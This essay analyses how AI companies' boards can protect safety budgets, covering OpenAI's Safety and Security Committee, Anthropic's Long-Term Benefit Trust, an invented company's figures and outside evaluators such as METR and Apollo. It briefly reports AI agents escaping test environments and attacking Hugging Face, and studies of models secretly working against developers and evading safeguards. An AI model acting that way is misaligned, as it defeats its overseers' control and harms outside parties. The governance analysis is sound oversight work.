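Separate safety teams often learn about a problem late. By the time a product team hands over a finished model, it may have promised customers a release date, and a flaw that would have taken a day to fix during training may now take a month. The product team also has more data and more people who understand the model. Safety staff who first raise objections at the end can easily look like outsiders who don't understand the work.

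The Columbia investigators saw this problem at NASA too. They criticised the safety office's dependence, but they also found that system safety engineering was cut off from mainstream engineering and too weak to affect the shuttle's design. Before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, the people most worried about the actual danger were engineers working on the shuttle and its boosters. Even a well-funded, separate safety office would have needed those engineers to tell it what they knew.

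Separating safety work can also give other employees an excuse to leave safety to someone else. A product engineer may skip a check because they expect a reviewer to do it later, while the reviewer assumes the engineer has already done it. In 2024, OpenAI's leaders reasonably called for a tight feedback loop between safety work and model development, although their own separate safety team had reportedly been short of compute for months.

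These arguments are strongest for work on a particular product. An engineer who builds filters against misuse needs to know how customers use the model and when the next version will arrive. The arguments are weaker for research into dangers that products don't yet pose, because a product manager who takes charge of the researchers has a reason to move them to more urgent work.

### When reserved money replaces other money

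Ring-fencing can fail even when nobody touches the reserved money, because money is fungible, meaning the reserved funds can replace money that would have gone to safety anyway. If a board reserves $20 million for safety and managers withdraw $20 million they had already planned to spend on it, the safety programme gains no funding.

Economists have studied this problem in foreign aid. *Public financing of health in developing countries*, a 2010 *Lancet* study by Chunling Lu and colleagues, used data from 1995 to 2006 to test whether governments spent less of their own money on health when they received more health aid, after allowing for other influences such as national income. For each extra dollar of health aid, governments cut their own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14, depending on the spending data used. At the lower figure, most of the aid still added to total health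 spending, but at the higher one the total fell.

It is hard to estimate what a government would have spent without the aid. A recession might have led it to cut its health budget anyway, and might also have led donors to send more aid. Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid reanalysed the data in 2012 and found that the result depended heavily on a few unusual observations and on data of doubtful quality. Without these, they found no significant displacement. The original study is therefore more useful as a method for detecting fungibility than as an estimate of its size.

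Money can also stay in the right department but move to a different purpose. Dominique van de Walle and Ren Mu (2007) compared Vietnamese communities that took part in a World Bank project to repair rural roads with similar communities that did not. The project led to fewer repaired roads than the Bank had intended, but local governments built more new ones, so most of the money was still spent on roads. Similarly, if an AI company reserves money for safety research, managers could shift the existing safety budget to running misuse filters.

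A director can roughly estimate displacement by comparing the safety staff with other research teams. Suppose the safety staff used 40 million chip-hours from the company's common pool last year. The board reserves another 20 million for them, but their total use rises to only 45 million, so they now get 25 million from the pool. If the pool allocations of other research teams grew by 10 per cent, the safety staff could have expected 44 million from it. Managers have in effect taken back 19 million of the 20 million reserved hours. The comparison is imperfect, since a safety project may have ended or a product team may have had an unusual year, but managers should be able to explain most of a gap that large.

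The simplest protection is a minimum for the total instead of a protected supplement. If the board requires that safety research get at least 60 million hours from all sources, managers gain nothing by withdrawing ordinary funding.

### Safety engineers inside, an independent reviewer outside

A company can place most of its safety engineers in product teams, where they can influence decisions early, and pay for a smaller group of reviewers from a budget that product managers don't control. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center works roughly this way.

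Suppose an AI company has 80 safety staff. It might embed 45 in product and training teams, keep 20 in a research group that studies future dangers, and employ 15 as reviewers. The embedded engineers help design each model and run most of the tests. The reviewers decide which tests are compulsory and whether a team may skip one, and they repeat a sample of the compulsory tests. The board approves the money and compute for the research and review groups separately.

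The reviewers need enough compute to run their own experiments. Without it, they could only read other people's analyses, like NASA's safety staff in 2003. They also need access to a model during training, because a reviewer who first sees it a week before release will mostly be checking documents.

The embedded engineers need some independence too, but the aircraft industry shows that this is hard to provide. US regulators let certain Boeing employees check the company's aircraft on the government's behalf. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing reorganised to give managers fewer chances to pressure these employees. In February 2024, a panel of experts appointed by the Federal Aviation Administration found that the change had helped, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. An AI company could let product managers direct an embedded safety engineer's daily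 work but have the head of safety decide the engineer's pay, promotion and dismissal.

A mixed design can decay if product managers gradually give embedded engineers ordinary product work, which time records would show. It can also decay if the company treats the reviewers as a substitute for early checks. In that case, reviewers would find a growing number of serious flaws only in the last weeks before a release. Someone with authority over the chief executive also has to protect the reviewers' own budget, because the mixed design doesn't.

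### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had power over the change because they supervise charities. They agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted conditions.

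Several of these conditions concern the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a member of that board. In O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The committee then had four members, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, had left it the previous year.

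The committee has used its power over releases. Kolter testified in court in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted. His testimony is quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the reorganisation. OpenAI has not published the reasons for the delays or how long they lasted, so outsiders can't tell whether any were expensive.

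The committee's power over money is much less clear. The agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025) does not mention a safety budget, but it requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The committee can refuse a cut to the safety researchers' compute if the cut counts as such an action, but may never see it if it counts as an ordinary budget decision. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its interpretation of "safety and security".

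The same definition affects what the company's directors may consider when they weigh a cut. On safety and security issues, the agreement with the California Attorney General allows them to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits. A director who classified a cut in safety compute as a safety issue could not defend it by saying it would raise earnings. If the rule covers budgets, this would be stronger protection than safety staff have at most companies.

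The agreement also doesn't let the committee choose or dismiss the head of safety. The nonprofit's board can appoint and remove the company's directors, who can replace the chief executive, but this is a very indirect way to protect the head of safety. In August 2026, OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed about whether the company had disbanded its Preparedness team. A director could ask whether the committee was asked to approve the change, and whether it did.

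The agreement is more helpful on staff. It requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, including access to models. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The nonprofit could probably use this clause to get analysts and computing power for the committee. The agreement does not expressly allow the committee to hire outside advisers, but it does not forbid this either.

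The nonprofit has so far shown little sign of using this right to support the committee. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help oversee the company, though it had hired people to make grants. In the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The committee's part-time members therefore seem to depend heavily on reports from the people they oversee. It is not known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes from test environments before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

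In September 2026 every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter was also a director of the company. In a dispute over resources, nearly everyone deciding for the nonprofit would also be responsible for the company's finances. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, to its board and the committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment appears to meet a condition that the nonprofit have a second director of its own. It also gives the committee another member who can judge technical evidence for himself.

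OpenAI can't drop these conditions on its own. The California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it. The nonprofit must also tell the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority. But the state could agree to weaker terms. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes because its structure was making it hard to sell shares at a good price.

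### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has given an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, power over who sits on its board, but no stated power over particular safety decisions. The trust's five trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic told investors that the trust's single special share "generally" lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors.

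That majority is less secure than it sounds. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains how the seven board seats were to work after the company's shares began trading in November 2026. The trust elects three directors alone. Other shareholders elect three, and the founders can choose all three because they hold 50.1 per cent of the vote. The trust nominates the seventh director, but a board committee must approve that person's appointment or removal, and the founders were expected to control this committee. If the trust and the founders disagreed about safety, each could have three reliable directors, and the seventh would decide.

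Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote, but only on general shareholder matters. They vote through a jointly owned company in which each continuing founder has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Los Angeles Times reports that the arrangement lasts until about three years after fewer than three founders remain at Anthropic. A safety programme that relies on the founders' support could therefore keep it for a long time, but if the founders changed their minds, the trust would have trouble replacing that support.

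Empty seats can also weaken the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), an analysis by the pseudonymous writer loops, describes the position shortly before the share sale. The trust was entitled to elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats had been empty since May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by others, with the chief executive entitled to break most ties. As a result, the trust could not count on a majority in a vote for about five months.

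None of the trust's known powers directly protects a safety budget. It can elect directors who care about safety and hope they defend the budget, but has no stated right to approve the amount. It can't directly dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and has no stated role in choosing the head of safety. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told La Nación that the trust cannot determine the everyday decisions of directors or managers. If it disagreed with them, it would have to remove directors, and might not be able to remove a majority.

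Published accounts differ on whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can stop a release. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a right to advance notice of certain important board actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Notice lets the trustees object or try to persuade their directors, but it is not a veto. However, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to block important decisions under undisclosed rules. The trust agreement was still unpublished when both pieces appeared in October 2026. Until its wording is clear, a director would be unwise to count on a veto over releases.

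Shareholders may be able to override the trust. When Anthropic announced it in 2023, the company said that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz, who considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. Such an override is defensible, since trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or extreme. But it means the trust protects the safety programme less against the people who run the company than against outside investors.

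A committee of Anthropic's board may help protect the safety budget. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. Both apparently owed their seats to the trust. The committee is much closer to the annual budget than the trustees are, so its charter matters at least as much as the trust's. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trustees, who could use a future commentary to say publicly that the company had cut safety research.

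### The powers each body has

The table covers only powers that the companies, the attorneys general or press reports have described. Unpublished contracts may add to them.

| Power | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Set or veto the safety budget | Not stated; possibly a veto, if the unpublished approval contract covers budget cuts | Not stated; can try to influence the budget through directors it elects |
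| Appoint or remove the head of safety | Not stated; the nonprofit's board can replace the company's directors | Not stated; can replace some directors |
| Stop a release | Yes | No clear veto; advance notice of some decisions, and one report of a power to block |
| Hire its own advisers | Not stated; the nonprofit can demand reasonable staff and resources | Not stated in public descriptions |

OpenAI's committee could protect some of the safety budget by using its clearest power, which is to hold back a model. If safety staff lacked the compute to finish their tests, the committee could delay the release until they got it. Managers would then lose more by refusing the compute than by providing it. This would not help researchers studying dangers that no current model poses, because no release would depend on their work. Protecting their funding requires a direct veto over cuts or a minimum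 set by the board.

Both companies could model the missing powers on existing standards and laws. Under professional standards for internal auditors, a company's board should approve the internal audit budget and the appointment and removal of the chief auditor. US law requires listed companies to let their audit committees hire their own lawyers and advisers, and to pay what the committee considers appropriate. Large US banks must have a chief risk officer who reports to a board committee as well as to the chief executive. Lawmakers and regulators adopted these rules after managers hid losses or took disastrous risks.

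A board could give a safety committee similar powers by changing its charter. The committee would approve the yearly budget for safety research and review, and managers would need its consent to cut the funding for either by more than, say, 5 per cent during the year. Hiring or dismissing the head of safety, or cutting that person's pay, would also require the committee's consent. The committee would have money to hire outside experts without asking the chief executive.

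Such a committee might start managing the safety programme itself, choosing experiments that its members understand poorly and becoming reluctant to criticise the results. It should therefore approve the programme's total budget and senior appointments, and leave the research to the staff. Four directors who meet once a quarter would probably lack the time to notice that a product team has borrowed the safety programme's chips, so the committee would also need at least one or two analysts of its own who can read the compute logs.

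## How would a board carry out the assessment?

To assess a safety programme, a board can adapt most of the questions US prosecutors use to judge whether a company's compliance programme is genuine. The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* helps prosecutors decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. Under the September 2024 version, they ask whether managers have refused compliance staff's requests for resources, and on what grounds. They compare the technology the company uses to find business with the technology it uses to detect risks. They also ask whether compliance staff report directly to the board, whether senior managers are present when they do, and whether a compliance concern has ever stopped or changed a deal. But prosecutors usually assess a programme after something has gone wrong, so the guide has little on how one would fare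 if income fell.

The Future of Life Institute's index grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators. None of the indicators' titles mentions money, staff or compute, though the institute's survey of companies has nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. The summer 2026 edition is more useful on who has authority over safety decisions. It advises OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, and finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. The grades are based partly on conduct, such as safety incidents and models' scores on standard tests, and partly on what companies publish or report about themselves. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey.

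*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 per cent. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

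Stelling and colleagues scored only documents, and acknowledge that a company may not do what its framework says. A company that copied the best practices from all its competitors' frameworks would score 54 per cent, three times the median, even if it hired no one to carry them out. A board can use the criteria to find missing rules, but not to check whether the safety team has the computing chips it needs.

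### Records and spending

The board should give the assessment to a director and an analyst who does not report to management. They need three years of safety budgets, with every revision, and actual spending. They also need lists of posts and vacancies, refused requests for compute, written objections to releases, and contracts with outside evaluators. The analyst should take these directly from payroll, the accounts and the software that schedules jobs on chips, because managers preparing a summary would choose what to leave out.

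Larkfield, an invented AI company, has these figures, in millions of dollars.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget, including safety | 400 | 700 | 1,200 |
| Safety budget | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Safety share of the research budget | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Actual safety spending | 39 | 46 | 48 |
| Budget for all other research | 360 | 650 | 1,140 |
| Actual spending on all other research | 371 | 684 | 1,182 |

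Larkfield's chief executive can truthfully tell the board that the safety budget has grown by half, and a critic can truthfully say that safety's share has halved. To choose between these descriptions, the directors need to know how much work the money has to cover. Larkfield did four large training runs in the first year and nine in the third, so actual safety spending per run fell from nearly $10 million to a little over $5 million. Automated tests might explain some of the drop, and managers should be able to say which tests.

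The gap between budget and spending is more worrying. Larkfield's safety staff spent $12 million less than their budget in the third year, while the other research teams overspent by $42 million. The records show that $4.8 million of the underspend came from 12 vacant posts and $7.2 million from unused compute. Late chips or a shortage of recruits probably don't explain this, since the other teams overspent.

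### Interviews without managers

Records can show that the safety staff did not use their compute, but the analyst has to interview the staff to learn why. The analyst should pick names at random from the payroll, since a list from the head of research might leave out people with complaints, and should add a few product engineers and recent leavers. Everyone should get the same questions: when they last asked for compute and what happened, which test they last skipped or shortened, and what their team would stop doing first if it lost a fifth of its budget.

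At Larkfield, the analyst interviews 12 of the 58 safety staff. Nine say they have stopped asking for large amounts of compute because the head of research always gives it to the next model. Two say their projects needed less than they expected. The nine could be exaggerating, so the analyst checks the scheduling records. She finds 31 refused requests in the first half of the year and four in the second, which fits their account.

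The analyst should report what people said without naming them, and leave out any detail that would identify them. In a team of six, that may mean giving the directors only the general point.

### A 20 per cent fall in income

In a budget stress test, the directors ask managers what they would cut, and who would make that decision, if income or compute fell by a stated amount. The directors should choose the scenario themselves. The US Federal Reserve sets the scenario when it tests large banks, so that a bank can't choose a mild recession to prepare for.

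Suppose Larkfield's income falls by 20 per cent, from $2,500 million to $2,000 million. The company had planned to spend all of the $2,500 million, and has no reserves it is willing to use. It can't cancel its contracts for chips and data centres, which cost $1,300 million. Managers must therefore cut $500 million, or 42 per cent, from the remaining $1,200 million of planned spending.

The finance chief asks each department to cut 42 per cent of its flexible spending. The head of safety reports to the head of research, who therefore decides which safety work to cut. Safety's $60 million consists of $28 million for 70 posts, $7 million for outside evaluators and $25 million for compute under contract. The head of research has to save about $14.6 million from the posts and evaluators, so he or she cancels the 12 vacant posts, ends the evaluators' contracts and dismisses seven people. Cutting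 safety's compute would save no money because Larkfield has to pay for the chips anyway, but half of the chips could serve paying customers, and the head of research agrees to hand those over.

| Safety programme ($ million) | Plan | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 28 (70 posts) | 20.4 (51 posts) |
| Outside evaluators | 7 | 0 |
| Compute | 25 | 12.5 |
| Total | 60 | 32.9 |

The safety programme has lost 45 per cent of its planned resources, though only seven of its 58 employees have lost their jobs. Thirty posts are for running tests that Larkfield's published safety framework requires, and cutting those tests could break California's SB 53. The other 40 posts are for research into future dangers, and no rule protects them. Twelve of those were already vacant and all seven job losses were among the rest, so Larkfield has 21 people for research it had planned to give to 40.

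The directors then work out who would have to be told. The head of research must inform the finance chief, and the outside evaluators are entitled to 30 days' notice. Nobody has to tell the board, which would see only a lower total for research at its next meeting. The framework hasn't changed, so Larkfield doesn't have to publish anything.

If the board had a rule that safety could not be cut by a larger percentage than the rest of research, safety would keep at least $47.6 million in this scenario, because the rest of research loses about 21 per cent. That is almost exactly what Larkfield spent on safety in the third year. The board could repeat the exercise with a shortage of chips instead of money.

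Managers who know that the exercise is about safety will protect safety, so it is better to ask for a plan for cuts across the whole company and look at the safety budget afterwards. The directors can also compare the plan with what managers did the last time they had to make cuts, which is the better guide if the two differ.

### Recording the verdict

Before seeing the next set of figures, the directors should write down what would change their minds. Otherwise a director who likes the chief executive could excuse almost any result. Larkfield's board might conclude that the programme would probably not survive a large fall in income. It could agree to revise that verdict if safety spending stays within 5 per cent of the budget for four quarters, managers fill at least eight of the vacant posts, and the rule on equal cuts has taken effect. If the verdict is favourable, the board should also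 record what would reverse it, such as managers taking chips from safety research without telling the board.

### How good is each kind of evidence?

The strongest evidence comes from occasions when the company gave something up to keep the safety programme intact. Evidence is weak if it is only slightly more likely to appear when a programme is lasting than when it is fragile, and misleading if it can improve while the programme gets worse. These ratings rest on reasoning about managers' incentives, since no one has measured how well each indicator predicts whether a programme will last.

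| Evidence | Rating and reason | How managers could satisfy it without improving safety | How to guard against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme kept its work going through an earlier downturn or change of leader | Strong: it has already survived such an event | Relabel product work as safety work | Follow projects by name from before the event |
| Safety staff delayed a release that product leaders wanted | Strong: the delay cost revenue | Blame safety for a launch that was late anyway | Read the launch schedule and messages from before the delay |
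| Actual spending matched the budget for several years | Fairly strong: managers had many chances to divert the money | Buy anything at the end of the year | Ask what the late spending produced |
| Cuts need the consent of someone with no stake in the launch | Fairly strong: managers can't act alone | Leave posts empty or take back chips, and call neither a cut | Define a cut to include both |
| The safety budget rose | Weak: prices and the amount of work may have risen faster | Move existing costs into the safety budget | Recalculate past years under the same definitions |
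| Few safety staff left | Weak: critics may have left already | Hire people who are unlikely to object | Interview past and present staff |
| Safety staff ran more tests or published more papers | Misleading: easy tests raise the count | Split one test into ten | Ask which results changed a release |
| No serious incident occurred | Misleading: rare accidents are unlikely in any one year | Look less hard for problems | Check how many problems staff searched for, and how |

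In a public reply to a critic, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company with the stronger kind of evidence, a list of decisions that had cost it commercially. They included support for SB 53 and strict safeguards against biological misuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. The list is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up some revenue for safety, but the company was growing fast at the time, so the list can't show what they would do if revenue were falling.

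Managers will eventually learn which figures the directors watch. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, concludes that no reasonable set of rules can withstand people determined to game them, and that companies also need a strong safety culture. That is probably right, but a board can still make gaming harder. Each quarter, besides reading the regular figures, it can inspect different projects closely and without warning. It should avoid tying bonuses to the number of tests or the safety share. It can also pick one favourable figure each quarter and ask the most sceptical person on the safety staff what is wrong with it.

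### Evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations for the first phase. Each has a narrow technical task:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice.
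- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. The two have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of how OpenAI monitors its models.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

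The published descriptions don't mention the safety budget, staffing or the division of compute. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The closest to such a check is a second project that Transluce and OpenAI intend to start in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. A board would learn something from it about the safety staff's authority, but nothing about their funding.

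OpenAI also limits whom some of the evaluators can talk to. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships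 with the evaluators.

The restrictions may be a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but they make the evaluators a poor source on whether safety staff are short of compute. A researcher who wanted to complain about the head of research would be unlikely to do so through a channel that OpenAI supervises. OpenAI's directors don't have this problem, because they can speak to any employee.

Anthropic began giving METR wider access in October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise in public. Other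 evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

METR could plausibly examine resources at Anthropic. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and cites this sensitivity as one reason for offering evaluators deep access. Anthropic had already said that embedded evaluators would check figures like its 6 per cent safety share. If METR confirmed that number, a director would know that Anthropic had calculated it correctly, but not whether 6 per cent was enough or who could reduce it next quarter.

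These evaluators concentrate on models because that is what companies brought them in to test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such work as extra evidence about what models can do and how well safeguards work. The law may slightly broaden what outside reviewers check. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If compliance means following the company's own framework, an auditor would have a reason to check the safety budget only where the framework promised one. A board that wants an outside opinion sooner can add to an evaluator's contract the questions of whether the safety staff received the compute in their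 budget and what work they left undone.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. None of them concerns the number of safety staff or their budget.

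*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of this argument in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR had its wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

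A board therefore needs to judge resources and results separately. If Anthropic had spent half as much on monitoring, the models would have been no more capable and METR might have reached the same verdict on risk, so the good result had little to do with the strength of the safety programme. A company might also fund its safety staff generously for years, only for them to find that nobody knows how to make the next model safe. It would be foolish to cut the programme because of that result.

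A verdict on results also goes out of date quickly. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If that continues, each finding that relies on models being too weak to cause a catastrophe will go out of date sooner than the last. A verdict on resources should last longer, provided that the rules protecting the budget stay in place.

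Sometimes the right verdict on results is that nobody knows. In an earlier review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. The claim could still be true, but a board in that position should ask whether the safety staff lacked the time or compute to make a better case or whether no one yet knows how to make one, because more money would help only with a lack of time or compute.

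Directors can also see more than the public can. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help other developers. That reason doesn't apply to Anthropic's own directors, who can ask for the full version and a private conversation with METR. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, so it has less reason than a paid consultant to soften what it tells directors. AI companies do, however, give it free use of their models.

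### Testing whether the indicators work

No published study appears to have tested whether any of these indicators predicts how long an AI safety programme will last. The research on factories and mines shows that financial pressure can make work more dangerous, but it measured injuries, not whether safety departments survived. The histories of OpenAI's and Microsoft's teams suggest which indicators matter, but it is easy to pick indicators that fit after a team has closed.

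A better study would record the indicators first, then wait to see which teams survive. In early 2027, researchers could list every safety team at the main AI companies, including small teams, and score each on its spending record, its reporting line, and who must consent to cuts. They would define survival in advance, for instance as a team keeping at least 80 per cent of its staff time and compute and still doing its main tasks two years later. People who had not seen the original scores would then judge which teams survived. The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 makes this a good time to start, because some of the companies may soon have to cut costs.

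The main obstacle is the small number of teams. Suppose the researchers found 40, half of them with a protected budget. If 70 per cent of the protected teams and 30 per cent of the others survived, a standard statistical test would detect the difference about three times in four. If the figures were 60 and 40 per cent, it would detect the difference only about one time in four. Teams at the same company also share a chief executive and finances, so 40 teams would provide less information than 40 separate companies.

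Researchers could enlarge the sample with drug safety departments and content moderation teams at social media companies, though what protects those teams may not protect AI researchers. They would also need confidential budgets, which companies might show to evaluators already working inside the company. Companies that let researchers in are probably more confident about their safety programmes than those that refuse, so the study could overstate how often programmes survive.

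An experiment would give clearer evidence. A company with twelve safety projects could choose six at random and require the board's consent before managers cut their money or compute. After two years, it could compare how much of its planned work each group had finished. Managers might make up the savings by cutting the unprotected six more, which would make the protection look more effective than it was. The company would also have to track how much of the planned work was finished across all twelve.
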